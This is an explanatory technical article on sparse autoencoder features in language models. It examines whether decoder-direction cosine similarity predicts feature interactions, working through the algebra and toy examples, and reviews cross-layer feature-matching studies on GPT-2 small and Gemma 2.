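# Does the similarity of decoder directions predict which sparse features interact in a language model?

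## Sparse features, decoder directions and what it means for features to interact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal state into parts people can understand. It rewrites the state at each point in a text as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and many features are active on a recognisable subject, such as legal terms or the word "with". A dictionary alone does not explain how the model gets from one feature to the next, so researchers also want to know which features interact. Measuring the angle between two features' directions takes very little computation and gives a guess at whether they interact. The accuracy of that guess depends a good deal on what "interact" means.

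### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used as a test case in this research. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the original vector plus the outputs of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

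Two kinds of layer add vectors to the residual stream. An attention layer takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector.

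Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector written by one layer stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. This is the main reason to expect decoder directions to be related to influence between features. However, layers also contain nonlinear steps, so a layer's response to two inputs together need not equal the sum of its responses to each, which is the main reason to doubt the relationship.

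### Reading with one vector, writing with another

To build an SAE, researchers pick one place in the model, often the residual stream after some layer, and collect the vectors h that occur there over a large body of text. They then train a pair of equations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ z_i d_i + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. Row i of the matrix W_enc is feature i's encoder direction. Its dot product with h, plus a constant from b_enc, gives a raw score, and the function σ sets most of these scores to zero. Some SAEs zero out scores that are negative or below a threshold, while others keep only the k largest. The result, z_i, is the feature's activation on that token. The second equation is the decoder. It scales each active feature's decoder direction d_i by z_i and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of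 active features small.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which defines it, and the equations don't require the two to match. In early work, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix for both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, partly because they expected the two directions to be the same or nearly the same. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) let them differ in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and in a replication published with that paper, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5.

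The gap makes sense because the encoder has to distinguish features that have similar effects. For example, several features may respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They contribute similarly to h, so their decoder directions are similar, but the encoder distinguishes them better if their encoder directions tilt away from one another. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes this arrangement. Decoder directions therefore don't determine when a feature is active, which limits any method based on them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that this depends on the encoder weights and the selection rule in σ, and that an SAE can have a decoder direction in the right place for a feature that is rarely selected as active.

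### Decoder cosine and its scale

The decoder cosine of two features is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

cos(i, j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. The two features may belong to one SAE or to SAEs at different layers, as long as their decoder directions lie in the same space.

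A cosine of 0.4 between two directions, an angle of about 66 degrees, is large in 768 dimensions. If one direction is fixed and the other is drawn at random, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. This is because the cosine is the random unit vector's coordinate along the fixed direction, and the vector's 768 squared coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/768. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore about eleven standard deviations from zero. Even the largest cosine among 24,576 random candidates would typically be only about 0.15. The standard deviation is smaller in wider models, at about 0.021 for Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries.

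Random directions are a weak baseline, though. An SAE with 24,576 features in 768 dimensions has 32 directions for every dimension, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and training doesn't place them at random. Similarity above chance shows that two directions are related, but not how they are related.

### Three meanings of "interact"

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an SAE at a middle layer has two features active on the token "bank" in the sentence "She paid the cheque into the bank". The *bank* feature responds to the word in any sense and has an activation of 4. The *money* feature responds to financial contexts and has an activation of 3. At a later layer, a feature for financial institutions has an activation of 10.

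Downstream influence is the change in a later feature caused by changing an earlier one. If removing the *bank* feature makes the institutions feature fall from 10 to 1, the influence of *bank* in this sentence is 9. If removing *money* instead makes it fall to 2, the influence of *money* is 8. Influence runs from earlier features to later ones and depends on context. In a sentence about a muddy river bank, for example, the institutions feature might be inactive with or without the *bank* feature. To predict this kind of interaction, researchers would use the cosine between the earlier feature and the later one.

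A joint effect is the part of two features' combined effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose removing *bank* lowers the later institutions feature by 9 and removing *money* lowers it by 8. The sum predicts a drop of 17 when both are removed, but the institutions feature's activation was only 10. If it falls to zero, the actual drop is 10 and the joint effect is the difference of 7. In this example the institutions feature behaves much like a logical AND, which needs both inputs. For a joint effect, the relevant cosine is the one between *bank* and *money*, two features of the same layer. The effect is measured here on a later feature, but it could also be measured on the probability of the next word.

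Features can have joint effects even though the decoder is a plain sum. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, explain that removing two features subtracts exactly the sum of their contributions at that layer, but the layers above can make the two changes reinforce or suppress each other. If everything above were a linear function of h, the joint effect would be exactly zero. The size of the effect can also depend on which other features are present, so their definition averages over many sets of other features.

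Reconstruction overlap is computed within the SAE and involves no later layer. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines it as (d_i · d_j) z_i z_j and averages it over text. If *bank* and *money* have decoder directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25, their overlap on this token is 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3. The squared length of their summed contributions is then 16 + 9 + 2 × 3 = 31, whereas perpendicular directions would give 25. On the river-bank sentence, *money* is off, so the overlap is zero even though the cosine is still 0.25. The average overlap is the product of the cosine, the share of tokens on which both features are active, and the mean product of their activations on those tokens. The paper calls positive overlap constructive and negative overlap destructive, but warns that neither label implies benefit or harm to the model's behaviour.

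The formula for reconstruction overlap includes the cosine similarity between decoder directions, so cosine necessarily carries information about that overlap. It has no such direct link to the other two kinds of interaction. When a paper reports that cosine "predicts interactions", it may mean any of the three, and evidence for one kind does not carry over to another without further argument.

### Ablation, Jacobians and co-activation

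Ablation is the most direct way to measure influence. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, subtract the feature's contribution z_i d_i from the vector there, and run the remaining layers on the result. The effect is the change in a later feature or in the model's prediction. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect on a later feature as how much it would change, on inputs where both features are active, if the earlier one were zero and all else stayed the same. Activation scales differ widely between features, so some researchers divide the change by the later feature's standard deviation before comparing pairs.

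A Jacobian measures the effect of changing a feature slightly rather than removing it. For a given input, it is a table of derivatives in which each entry gives the change in a later feature per tiny change in an earlier one. In the bank example, if raising the *bank* feature by 0.1 raises the institutions feature by 0.2, the entry is 2. Ablation moved the *bank* feature by 4 units and produced a change of 9, or 2.25 per unit. The two results differ whenever the response curves or hits a threshold as the earlier feature falls to zero. The full table can also be very large. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate that two SAEs of about 32,000 features each give around a trillion entries on a batch of 1,000 tokens. They compute only the entries for active features, which leaves 1,024 per token when 32 are active on each side.

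Co-activation means that two features are active on the same token. Measuring it requires counting activations over a large body of text, but no intervention. One common measure divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. Co-activation doesn't show that one feature influences the other, because both can respond to the same word by unrelated routes. Balcells and colleagues also warn that a correlation based on fewer than about ten shared tokens may be spurious.

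### Why researchers want a cheap predictor

Two neighbouring layers with 24,576 features each have 24,576², or about 604 million, pairs of an earlier and a later feature. GPT-2 small has eleven steps from one layer to the next, which makes more than 6 billion such pairs in total. Ablation doesn't need a separate run for each pair, because a single run with one feature removed shows the change in every later feature. But each feature is active on only a small share of tokens and its effect varies between texts, so every feature needs its own runs on many texts. Measuring joint effects takes far more runs, because one layer has about 302 million possible pairs of features and each pair needs its own run with both features removed.

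By contrast, one matrix multiplication gives the cosines for all 604 million pairs. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach "data-free" because no text has to pass through the model. Some other quantities take almost as little compute, such as the connection weight, which compares what an earlier feature writes with what a later one reads. Decoder cosine is the simplest and needs no encoder.

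Features with related meanings tend to have similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from SAEs of several sizes and found that features with related subjects, such as those for Arabic script, sat close together. They conjectured that such features call for similar behaviour from the model and so produce similar patterns in its neurons. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, gives examples from two SAEs at the same layer of GPT-2 small. Two features that respond to "with" have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A feature that responds to "make sure" has a cosine similarity of 0.352 with its nearest candidate in the smaller SAE, which responds to words like "suggest" and "note". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that shared meaning should be measured by decoder similarity rather than encoder similarity, because the pressure to keep few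 features active can by itself make encoders similar.

Two features with similar meanings don't necessarily interact. Features for Monday and Tuesday may have similar directions without either causing the other. Conversely, features for *bank* and *money* could have perpendicular directions and still combine to activate a third feature. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that cosine similarity measures whether two features write in similar directions, not whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other. Inferring interaction from similarity is safest when a feature simply persists, so that an SAE at the next layer learns a near copy of it. The similar direction and the influence then both come from the vector that remains in the residual stream.

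### Precision and recall

To use cosine as a predictor, researchers choose a threshold and predict an interaction for every pair above it. Precision is the share of predicted interactions that are real. Recall is the share of real interactions that the rule predicted. Suppose researchers test all of 1,000 pairs by ablation and find 50 real interactions (invented figures again):

| Cosine threshold | Pairs above it | Real interactions among them | Precision | Recall |
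|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 80% |

Picking pairs at random would give a precision of 5%, so the rule beats chance at every threshold. At 0.7, it is usually right when it predicts an interaction, but it misses two thirds of the actual interactions. Two researchers could therefore accept the same results and still disagree about whether cosine similarity is reliable. Someone who wants a few good leads to check by hand needs high precision, while someone who wants a complete map of how features feed into one another needs high recall.

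Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a count of the real interactions that doesn't depend on cosine. Getting that count means running much of the compute-heavy search that the cosine rule was supposed to replace. Researchers who ablate only the pairs with the highest cosines can report precision, but they can't know how many interactions they missed among the other pairs. The count of 50 also depends on how large a change has to be to count as an interaction, so a stricter cutoff can change both percentages even if the features stay the same.

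## What the algebra predicts

Calculus gives formulas for two of the three kinds of interaction: the influence of an earlier feature on a later one, and the joint effect of two features in the same layer. Each formula reduces to a cosine under certain assumptions, so decoder similarity should predict these interactions when those assumptions hold. The third kind, reconstruction overlap, needs no derivation because its definition includes the dot product of the two decoder directions.

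### Influence through one layer

Take a layer that adds F(h) to the residual stream, so that a token's vector changes from h to h + F(h). One SAE describes the vector before the layer, and a second SAE describes it afterwards. Feature j of the second SAE has an encoder direction w_j. Its pre-activation, the raw score that σ then keeps or sets to zero, is

a_j = w_j · (h + F(h)) + b_j

Raising feature i of the first SAE by a small amount ε adds ε d_i to h. The residual stream carries that vector past the layer unchanged. The layer's output also changes, by about ε J_F(h) d_i, where J_F(h) is the Jacobian of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Per unit of feature i, the pre-activation of feature j therefore changes by

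w_j · d_i + w_jᵀ J_F(h) d_i

The first term is the direct path along the residual stream, and it equals the connection weight of the two features. It has the same form as the "virtual weights" that Elhage and colleagues define between any two layers, which are the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. The second term is the influence that passes through the layer's computation.

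Farnik and colleagues use the chain rule to write out the second term for an MLP. Let neuron m have input weights u_m and output weights o_m, and let φ'(s_m) be the slope of its nonlinear function at its current input s_m. Then, leaving normalisation aside for now,

w_jᵀ J_F(h) d_i = Σ_m (w_j · o_m) φ'(s_m) (u_m · d_i)

Each neuron contributes a product of three numbers: how strongly feature i affects the neuron's input, the slope of the neuron's activation function at its current input, and how strongly the neuron's output affects feature j. An MLP in GPT-2 small has one such product for each of its 3,072 neurons, alongside a single direct term. None of these products includes the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of i and j.

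Farnik and colleagues place one SAE on the MLP's input and the other on its output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. This removes the direct term, so the sum over neurons is the whole influence and the cosine doesn't approximate any part of it. They also note that with an SAE that keeps only the k largest scores, the derivative of the activation itself is zero unless both features are selected on that token.

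### When cosine can stand in for influence

Decoder cosine approximates this influence if w_j points along d_j and the layer's own term is small. The first condition makes w_j · d_i equal to the cosine times the length of w_j, for decoder directions of length 1. Because the length of w_j differs between features, the cosine can rank candidate inputs to one later feature but can't compare influence on two different later features.

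The first assumption holds better in some SAEs than in others. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that encoder and decoder directions align closely in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a looser match, with a mean cosine of 0.57, in an SAE trained on embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text. In that SAE, features whose decoder directions were close to another feature's tended to have a larger gap between their own encoder and decoder directions. The paper attributes this to encoders tilting away from their neighbours, as with the base64 features. If the same holds in language models, substituting d_j for w_j is least accurate for pairs with high cosines, which are the pairs that a cosine rule selects.

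An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that d_i and d_j have a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, and that w_j and d_j have a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The angle between w_j and d_i can then be anywhere from 14 to 106 degrees, which gives a cosine between 0.97 and −0.27. If the component of w_j perpendicular to d_j pointed in a random direction, the cosine would usually be close to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. But tilting encoders away from similar features can lower the training loss, so the direction is probably not random and the true cosine may often be lower than 0.35.

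As for the second assumption, a vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, which favours cosine. But Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights have a very negative cosine similarity, and suggest that these neurons may cancel such vectors. Two small cases with a single neuron show how much a layer can change. In both, every vector has length 1, each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and the neuron's slope is 1.

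In the first case, features i and j share the direction u, and the neuron reads u and writes −u. The direct term is 1 and the neuron contributes −1, so feature i has no influence on feature j, and the decoder cosine of 1 is a false positive. In the second case, the two features are perpendicular, and the neuron reads d_i and writes d_j. The direct term is 0 and the neuron contributes 1, so the influence is 1, and the decoder cosine of 0 is a false negative.

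The second assumption is harder to satisfy when more layers separate the two SAEs. Each layer multiplies a small change by (I + J), where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of the layer's update. The product over n layers expands to 2ⁿ terms, only one of which is the direct path. That leaves seven other terms after three layers and 1,023 after ten. Many of these may be tiny, but cosine should generally predict influence less well across many layers than between neighbouring ones.

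### Direction and context

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but influence runs only from earlier features to later ones. Even if near copies of both features exist at both layers, so that each could feed into the other, the influence can be stronger in one direction. Suppose feature A has decoder and encoder directions that are both (1, 0), while feature B has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and encoder direction (0, 1). Their decoder cosine is 0.6. Along the direct path, the earlier A has an influence of 0 on the later B, because the first coordinate of B's encoder direction is 0. The earlier B has an influence of 0.6 on the later A.

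The cosine is also fixed for each pair of features, while J_F(h) depends on h. A neuron that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Feature i can therefore affect feature j through that neuron in some sentences but not in others. At best, the cosine could match some average of i's influence on j over many texts.

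Attention further weakens the link between decoder similarity and interaction. The residual stream carries a token's vector only at that token's position, so the direct term is zero for features on different tokens. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, an attention head multiplies an earlier token's vector by two matrices, W_V and then W_O, and adds the result to the current token's vector in proportion to an attention weight A. If the attention weights stay fixed, the influence of feature i at the earlier token on feature j at the current token is A w_jᵀ W_O W_V d_i. This would follow the cosine if W_O W_V copied directions unchanged, but a head can't copy every direction in a 768-dimensional stream because it works in a smaller subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

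*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) narrows the gap between a derivative and a full ablation by using integrated gradients, which average the derivative while scaling a layer's features from zero to their actual values on a given input. It then takes the root mean square over a dataset, so that positive and negative influences don't cancel. The method also discards directions that account for variance in one layer's activations but have no effect on the next layer. SAE training gives no incentive to discard them, because it rewards reconstructing everything that varies. Such a direction still has a cosine with every later feature, even though its influence is zero.

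The formula implies that two features of the same layer with nearly equal decoder directions have nearly equal influence, per unit of activation, on everything later in the model. Let v be the vector w_j + J_F(h)ᵀ w_j, so that a feature's influence on j is the dot product of its decoder direction with v. The influences of features i and k then differ by v · (d_i − d_k), which is at most the length of v times √(2 − 2 cos(i, k)). That square root is 0.32 for a cosine of 0.95 and 1.10 for a cosine of 0.4. This supports using decoder cosine to measure redundancy between features, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* recommends.

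### The joint effect of two features

The joint effect of features i and k concerns some output g, such as a later feature's pre-activation or the model's score for a particular next word. Let h₀ be the vector that remains when researchers remove both features. The joint effect compares four runs of the model:

g(h₀ + z_i d_i + z_k d_k) − g(h₀ + z_i d_i) − g(h₀ + z_k d_k) + g(h₀)

Ma and colleagues use the same alternating sum. For *bank* and *money* in the earlier example, the sum is 10 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 7.

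A Taylor expansion around h₀ shows what survives the subtraction. The constant terms cancel. So do the first-order terms, which are each feature's separate linear effect, and the terms that involve only one feature twice. To second order, this leaves

joint effect ≈ z_i z_k d_iᵀ H d_k

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of g. It describes how the slope of g in one direction changes as h moves in another. If g is affine (a linear function plus a constant), H is zero everywhere and so is the joint effect, whether the cosine is 0 or 0.99. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for any number of features.

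Reconstruction overlap is z_i z_k d_iᵀ d_k, which is the same expression without H. The joint effect is proportional to the cosine for every pair of directions only if H is a multiple of the identity matrix. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of zero, so proportionality requires their joint effect to be zero. Any two coordinate axes are perpendicular, so every off-diagonal entry of H must be zero. The sum and difference of two axes are also perpendicular, so the two corresponding diagonal entries must be equal. An SAE doesn't contain every possible direction, but this hardly loosens the condition, because the 302 million pairs in a layer of 24,576 features far outnumber the 295,296 independent entries of H in 768 dimensions.

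A multiple of the identity would mean that g curves equally in every direction, as the squared length of h does. A neuron is nothing like that. If g is the output of a neuron with input weights u, its Hessian is φ''(s) u uᵀ, and it curves only along u. The joint effect is then approximately

φ''(s) z_i z_k (u · d_i)(u · d_k)

Two features interact only if both change the input to the same neuron and the neuron's response is curved at that input. Neither condition involves the angle between the features. GPT-2's nonlinear function is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Its second derivative peaks at 0.80 when the neuron's input is 0, reaches zero at about ±1.4 and is slightly negative beyond that. The same two features can therefore strengthen or weaken each other, depending on the sentence.

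*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a similar measure in a different way. A crosscoder is like an SAE but describes several layers with one set of features. The measure bounds how far an MLP's output departs from what the strongest feature at each neuron would produce alone. The error from another feature depends on that feature's activation, its decoder direction's dot product with the neuron's input weights, and the size of the neuron's output weights, but not on the cosine between the two features. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input at a neuron, so most neurons combine contributions from many features. Because the measure is an upper bound, it stays above zero even where the neuron responds linearly and the joint effect is exactly zero.

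Similar features push a given neuron by similar amounts, so cosine has some relevance to an MLP. If a neuron's input weight vector u were a random unit vector in 768 dimensions, the product (u · d_i)(u · d_k) would average cos(i, k)/768, with a standard deviation of a little over 1/768. For a cosine of 0.4, the standard deviation at one neuron is nearly three times the average. This average signal would add up over thousands of neurons if they all affected g with the same sign. But some neurons raise any particular output and others lower it, so much of the signal should cancel. Trained weights also aren't random. If training has made a neuron detect *bank* together with *money*, its input weights point partly along both features' directions, even if those directions are far apart.

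Attention contains a joint term that needs no approximation. A head scores a pair of tokens by comparing the current token's query vector with the other token's key vector, and a softmax then turns the scores into weights. Liu and Deng show that the score before the softmax includes a sum of terms z_i z_k (q_i · k_k), up to a fixed scaling factor, where q_i is what feature i adds to the query and k_k is what feature k adds to the key. The derivation omits normalisation and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The dot product equals d_iᵀ M d_k, where M combines the head's query and key weights. Cosine would determine this product if M were a multiple of the identity, but a head with 64 dimensions can't have such an M in a stream of 768, because at least 704 dimensions have no effect on its queries. M also needn't be symmetric, so swapping which feature is on which token can change the result.

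### A worked example with one neuron

Consider a ReLU neuron in three dimensions with input weights (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1.5. It adds the first two coordinates, subtracts 1.5, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Every feature has an activation of 1, and nothing else is active.

| Decoder directions | Cosine | Output, first alone | Output, second alone | Output, both | Joint effect |
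|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (0.312, 0, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0.95, 0.312, 0) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

The perpendicular features in the first row have a joint effect because each supplies 1 towards a threshold of 1.5. The features in the second row are nearly parallel, but almost all of their similarity lies in the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the neuron. The third row has the same cosine as the second but the largest joint effect, because both of its features lie in coordinates that affect the neuron. Cosine therefore doesn't rank the three pairs correctly by joint effect.

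The second-order formula fails here as well. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev et al., 2025), which derives second derivatives for a whole transformer block, states that ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The formula therefore predicts a joint effect of zero in all three rows. The real effect comes from crossing the threshold. In the first row, raising the second feature from 0 to 1 by itself lifts the neuron's input only to −0.5, so its output stays at zero. With the first feature already present, the neuron switches on when the second feature reaches 0.5, and its output rises by 0.5 as that feature increases to 1. For features with large activations, researchers need to measure the joint effect with all four runs rather than rely on derivatives at one point.

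The joint effect also depends on which other features are active. If they add 1.5 to the neuron's input, the outputs in the first row become 0 for neither feature, 1 for either alone and 2 for both. The joint effect is then zero because the neuron responds linearly over this range.

An SAE's encoder can behave the same way, because it too applies a threshold. Droste and colleagues describe how two features that each have a low cosine with a later feature can activate it together, when their sum moves the residual stream into the region where that feature is active. This can happen even if the layers in between are linear, if researchers measure the later feature's activation rather than its pre-activation.

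### What normalisation adds

The MLP and attention layers of a transformer normalise the residual stream before reading it, and this step does introduce a dependence on cosine. In RMS normalisation, as described in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025), the layer divides a vector h by |h|/√n, where |h| is its length and n is its number of entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The values the layer reads therefore depend on |h|.

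The first derivative of |h| is the unit vector ĥ = h/|h|. Differentiating again gives the Hessian

(I − ĥĥᵀ) / |h|

It contains the identity matrix, which a single neuron's Hessian lacks. For two decoder directions of length 1, the second-order joint effect on the length is

z_i z_k [cos(i, k) − (d_i · ĥ)(d_k · ĥ)] / |h|

Two similar contributions lengthen a vector more than two perpendicular ones do, so the layer divides everything in the vector by a larger number.

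The effect on what a neuron reads follows from the same calculus. Apart from constant scales, a neuron with input weights u receives (u · h)/|h|, whose Hessian is

−[(u · ĥ) I + u ĥᵀ + ĥ uᵀ − 3 (u · ĥ) ĥĥᵀ] / |h|²

The first part contributes −(u · ĥ) z_i z_k cos(i, k)/|h|² to the joint effect. The other parts depend on how the two features align with h and u. Cosine therefore matters at every neuron, but its contribution is small when each feature makes up only a small part of h. The contribution also changes sign with u · ĥ. A positive cosine lowers positive readings and raises negative ones, so averaging signed joint effects over many texts could hide the relationship.

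For a sense of scale, suppose the rest of h has length 10 and a neuron reads only that part, with a reading of 1 when both features are absent. If each feature adds a vector of length 3, perpendicular to the rest, then either one alone lowers the reading to 0.958. Both together lower it to 0.921 if their cosine is 0 and to 0.860 if their cosine is 0.95, so the joint effects are about +0.005 and −0.055. If each feature adds a vector of length 1 instead, the joint effect at a cosine of 0.95 shrinks to −0.009. By comparison, the neuron in the worked example went from no output to 0.5 at a cosine of 0.

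GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Petrov and colleagues show that the subtraction adds no second derivatives because it is linear. The argument therefore also holds for LayerNorm, provided the mean of each decoder direction's entries is subtracted from that direction.

Normalisation thus gives a reason to expect a weak correlation between cosine and joint effects wherever later layers read the residual stream. The correlation should be clearest for features at the end of a model. After the last layer, only a final normalisation and a linear map are applied to the residual stream to produce the scores for each possible next word, before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Any joint effect on those scores therefore has to come from the normalisation.

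### Where cosine should succeed and fail

For downstream influence, the best case is a feature that the model carries unchanged along the residual stream. Cosine should predict influence well when:

- both features are on the same token
- the layers in between neither delete the earlier feature's direction nor turn it into something else that the later feature reads
- the later feature's encoder direction lies close to its decoder direction
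- the later feature is active on the texts in question, or close to its threshold.

In a related case, Droste and colleagues trained one SAE on an MLP's output and another on the residual stream immediately after it. No computation lies between these two points, so the influence of feature i on the pre-activation of a later feature j is exactly w_j · d_i. The cosine can then be misleading only because of the encoder's direction and length.

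Cosine similarity should miss influence that a layer computes, such as when a neuron reads one direction and writes another, or when attention moves information between tokens. It should falsely predict an interaction when a layer deletes a feature, when two features with similar decoder directions have encoders that point in different directions, or when the later feature is never selected.

A high cosine threshold should have good precision and poor recall. If w_j has length 1 and points along d_j, a pair with a cosine of 0.7 starts with a direct influence of 0.7, and a layer would have to contribute almost exactly −0.7 to cancel it. Far more pairs have cosines near zero. For these, the direct path contributes almost no influence, so any influence has to come from the layer's own computation. Recall should therefore be worst in layers that transform features more than they preserve them.

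The case for using cosine to predict joint effects is weaker. Cosine would predict them reliably only if the rest of the model curved equally in all directions, and normalisation contributes only a small amount of such curvature. For pairs with large activations and similar directions, cosine should be weakly related to the joint effect. It should fail for features that a neuron combines, such as *bank* and *money*, because the neuron's input weights and threshold determine whether those two features have a joint effect.

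## Studies that match features across layers by decoder similarity

Cosine similarity between decoder directions should predict interactions best when a model carries a feature unchanged from one layer to the next. Researchers who match features across layers look for such features, so their results are the strongest evidence for cosine similarity as a predictor. The earliest of these studies tried cosine similarity but did not adopt it.

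### Matching by activation statistics

In October 2024, Balcells and colleagues mapped the features of GPT-2 small using a public set of SAEs, one for the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and computed four statistics for pairs of features in neighbouring layers. Pearson correlation compares how strongly the two features are active, and Jaccard similarity measures how much the sets of tokens they are active on overlap. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one is also active, and necessity is the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one is also active.

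They called a feature "passed through" if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by reading descriptions of paired features and judging whether the meanings matched. A feature for the word "panic", for example, has a close counterpart in each layer from 0 to 5. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer by this standard, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. A method that finds only persistent features would leave many features unexplained.

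Features that disappeared might still have been in the residual stream even though the next SAE didn't represent them. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by looking for the missing directions in the next SAE's reconstruction error, and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. That fits the algebra, since layers can delete or transform a direction as well as carry it forward.

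They also searched for later features with exactly two strongly linked earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia was linked to two in layer 1, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Both had a necessity of at least 0.999, meaning that the Estonia feature was almost never active unless both of them were, which resembles a logical AND. Two other layer-1 features, both for current states or ongoing actions, were each almost always sufficient for a layer-2 feature for the word "currently", which resembles an OR. These statistics don't establish either gate. For example, a real AND would also have to be active whenever both earlier features are.

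Balcells and colleagues expected decoder cosine similarity to work to some extent, because neighbouring layers share a residual stream. But they noted that the direction a model uses for a given meaning may change over many layers, and that comparing weights ignores the text the model processes. They found cosine similarity "less useful on its own" and dropped it after early results, although they thought combining it with activation statistics might help. They published no figures for it, so this is an informal judgement about one set of SAEs.

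Activation statistics are unreliable or undefined for pairs of features that are rarely active together, whereas cosine similarity can be computed for every pair. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together on ten tokens or fewer.

Balcells and colleagues used ablation to check the activation statistics. For each statistic, they divided the scores into ten ranges and drew ten random feature pairs from each range at each of the 11 steps between layers, for up to 1,100 pairs. They set the earlier feature to zero, added back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and recorded the absolute value of the average change in the later feature. The average effect rose with every statistic, most weakly with Jaccard similarity. They plotted the effects without giving a correlation coefficient and describe the statistics as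 at least weak indicators of causal effect.

This check didn't include cosine similarity, so it can't show whether cosine would have done better or worse. The design could also hide real influence. As Balcells and colleagues point out, if either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, removing only one of them changes nothing. Taking the average before the absolute value also lets increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others.

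### One-to-one matching

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) proposed matching features from their weights alone. The method pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between decoder directions. For directions of length 1,

‖d_i − d_k‖² = 2 − 2 cos(i, k)

so the pairing with the smallest total distance is also the one with the largest total cosine. The method can also "fold" activation thresholds into the decoder directions, which adds information about how strongly each feature tends to be active. When Balagansky and colleagues matched layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 20, pairs with small distances had similar meanings. Pairs with large distances were features for which the method had found no similar partner.

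One-to-one matching has to pair those features anyway. It can also pair a feature with something other than its nearest neighbour, because that neighbour is already matched to another feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that, in SAEs that differ only in their random initialization, any neighbour closer than a feature's assigned partner already belonged to another pair. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that encoder and decoder matching can agree on a feature's partner even when the cosines are only moderate. Studies therefore need to report the cosine of each match.

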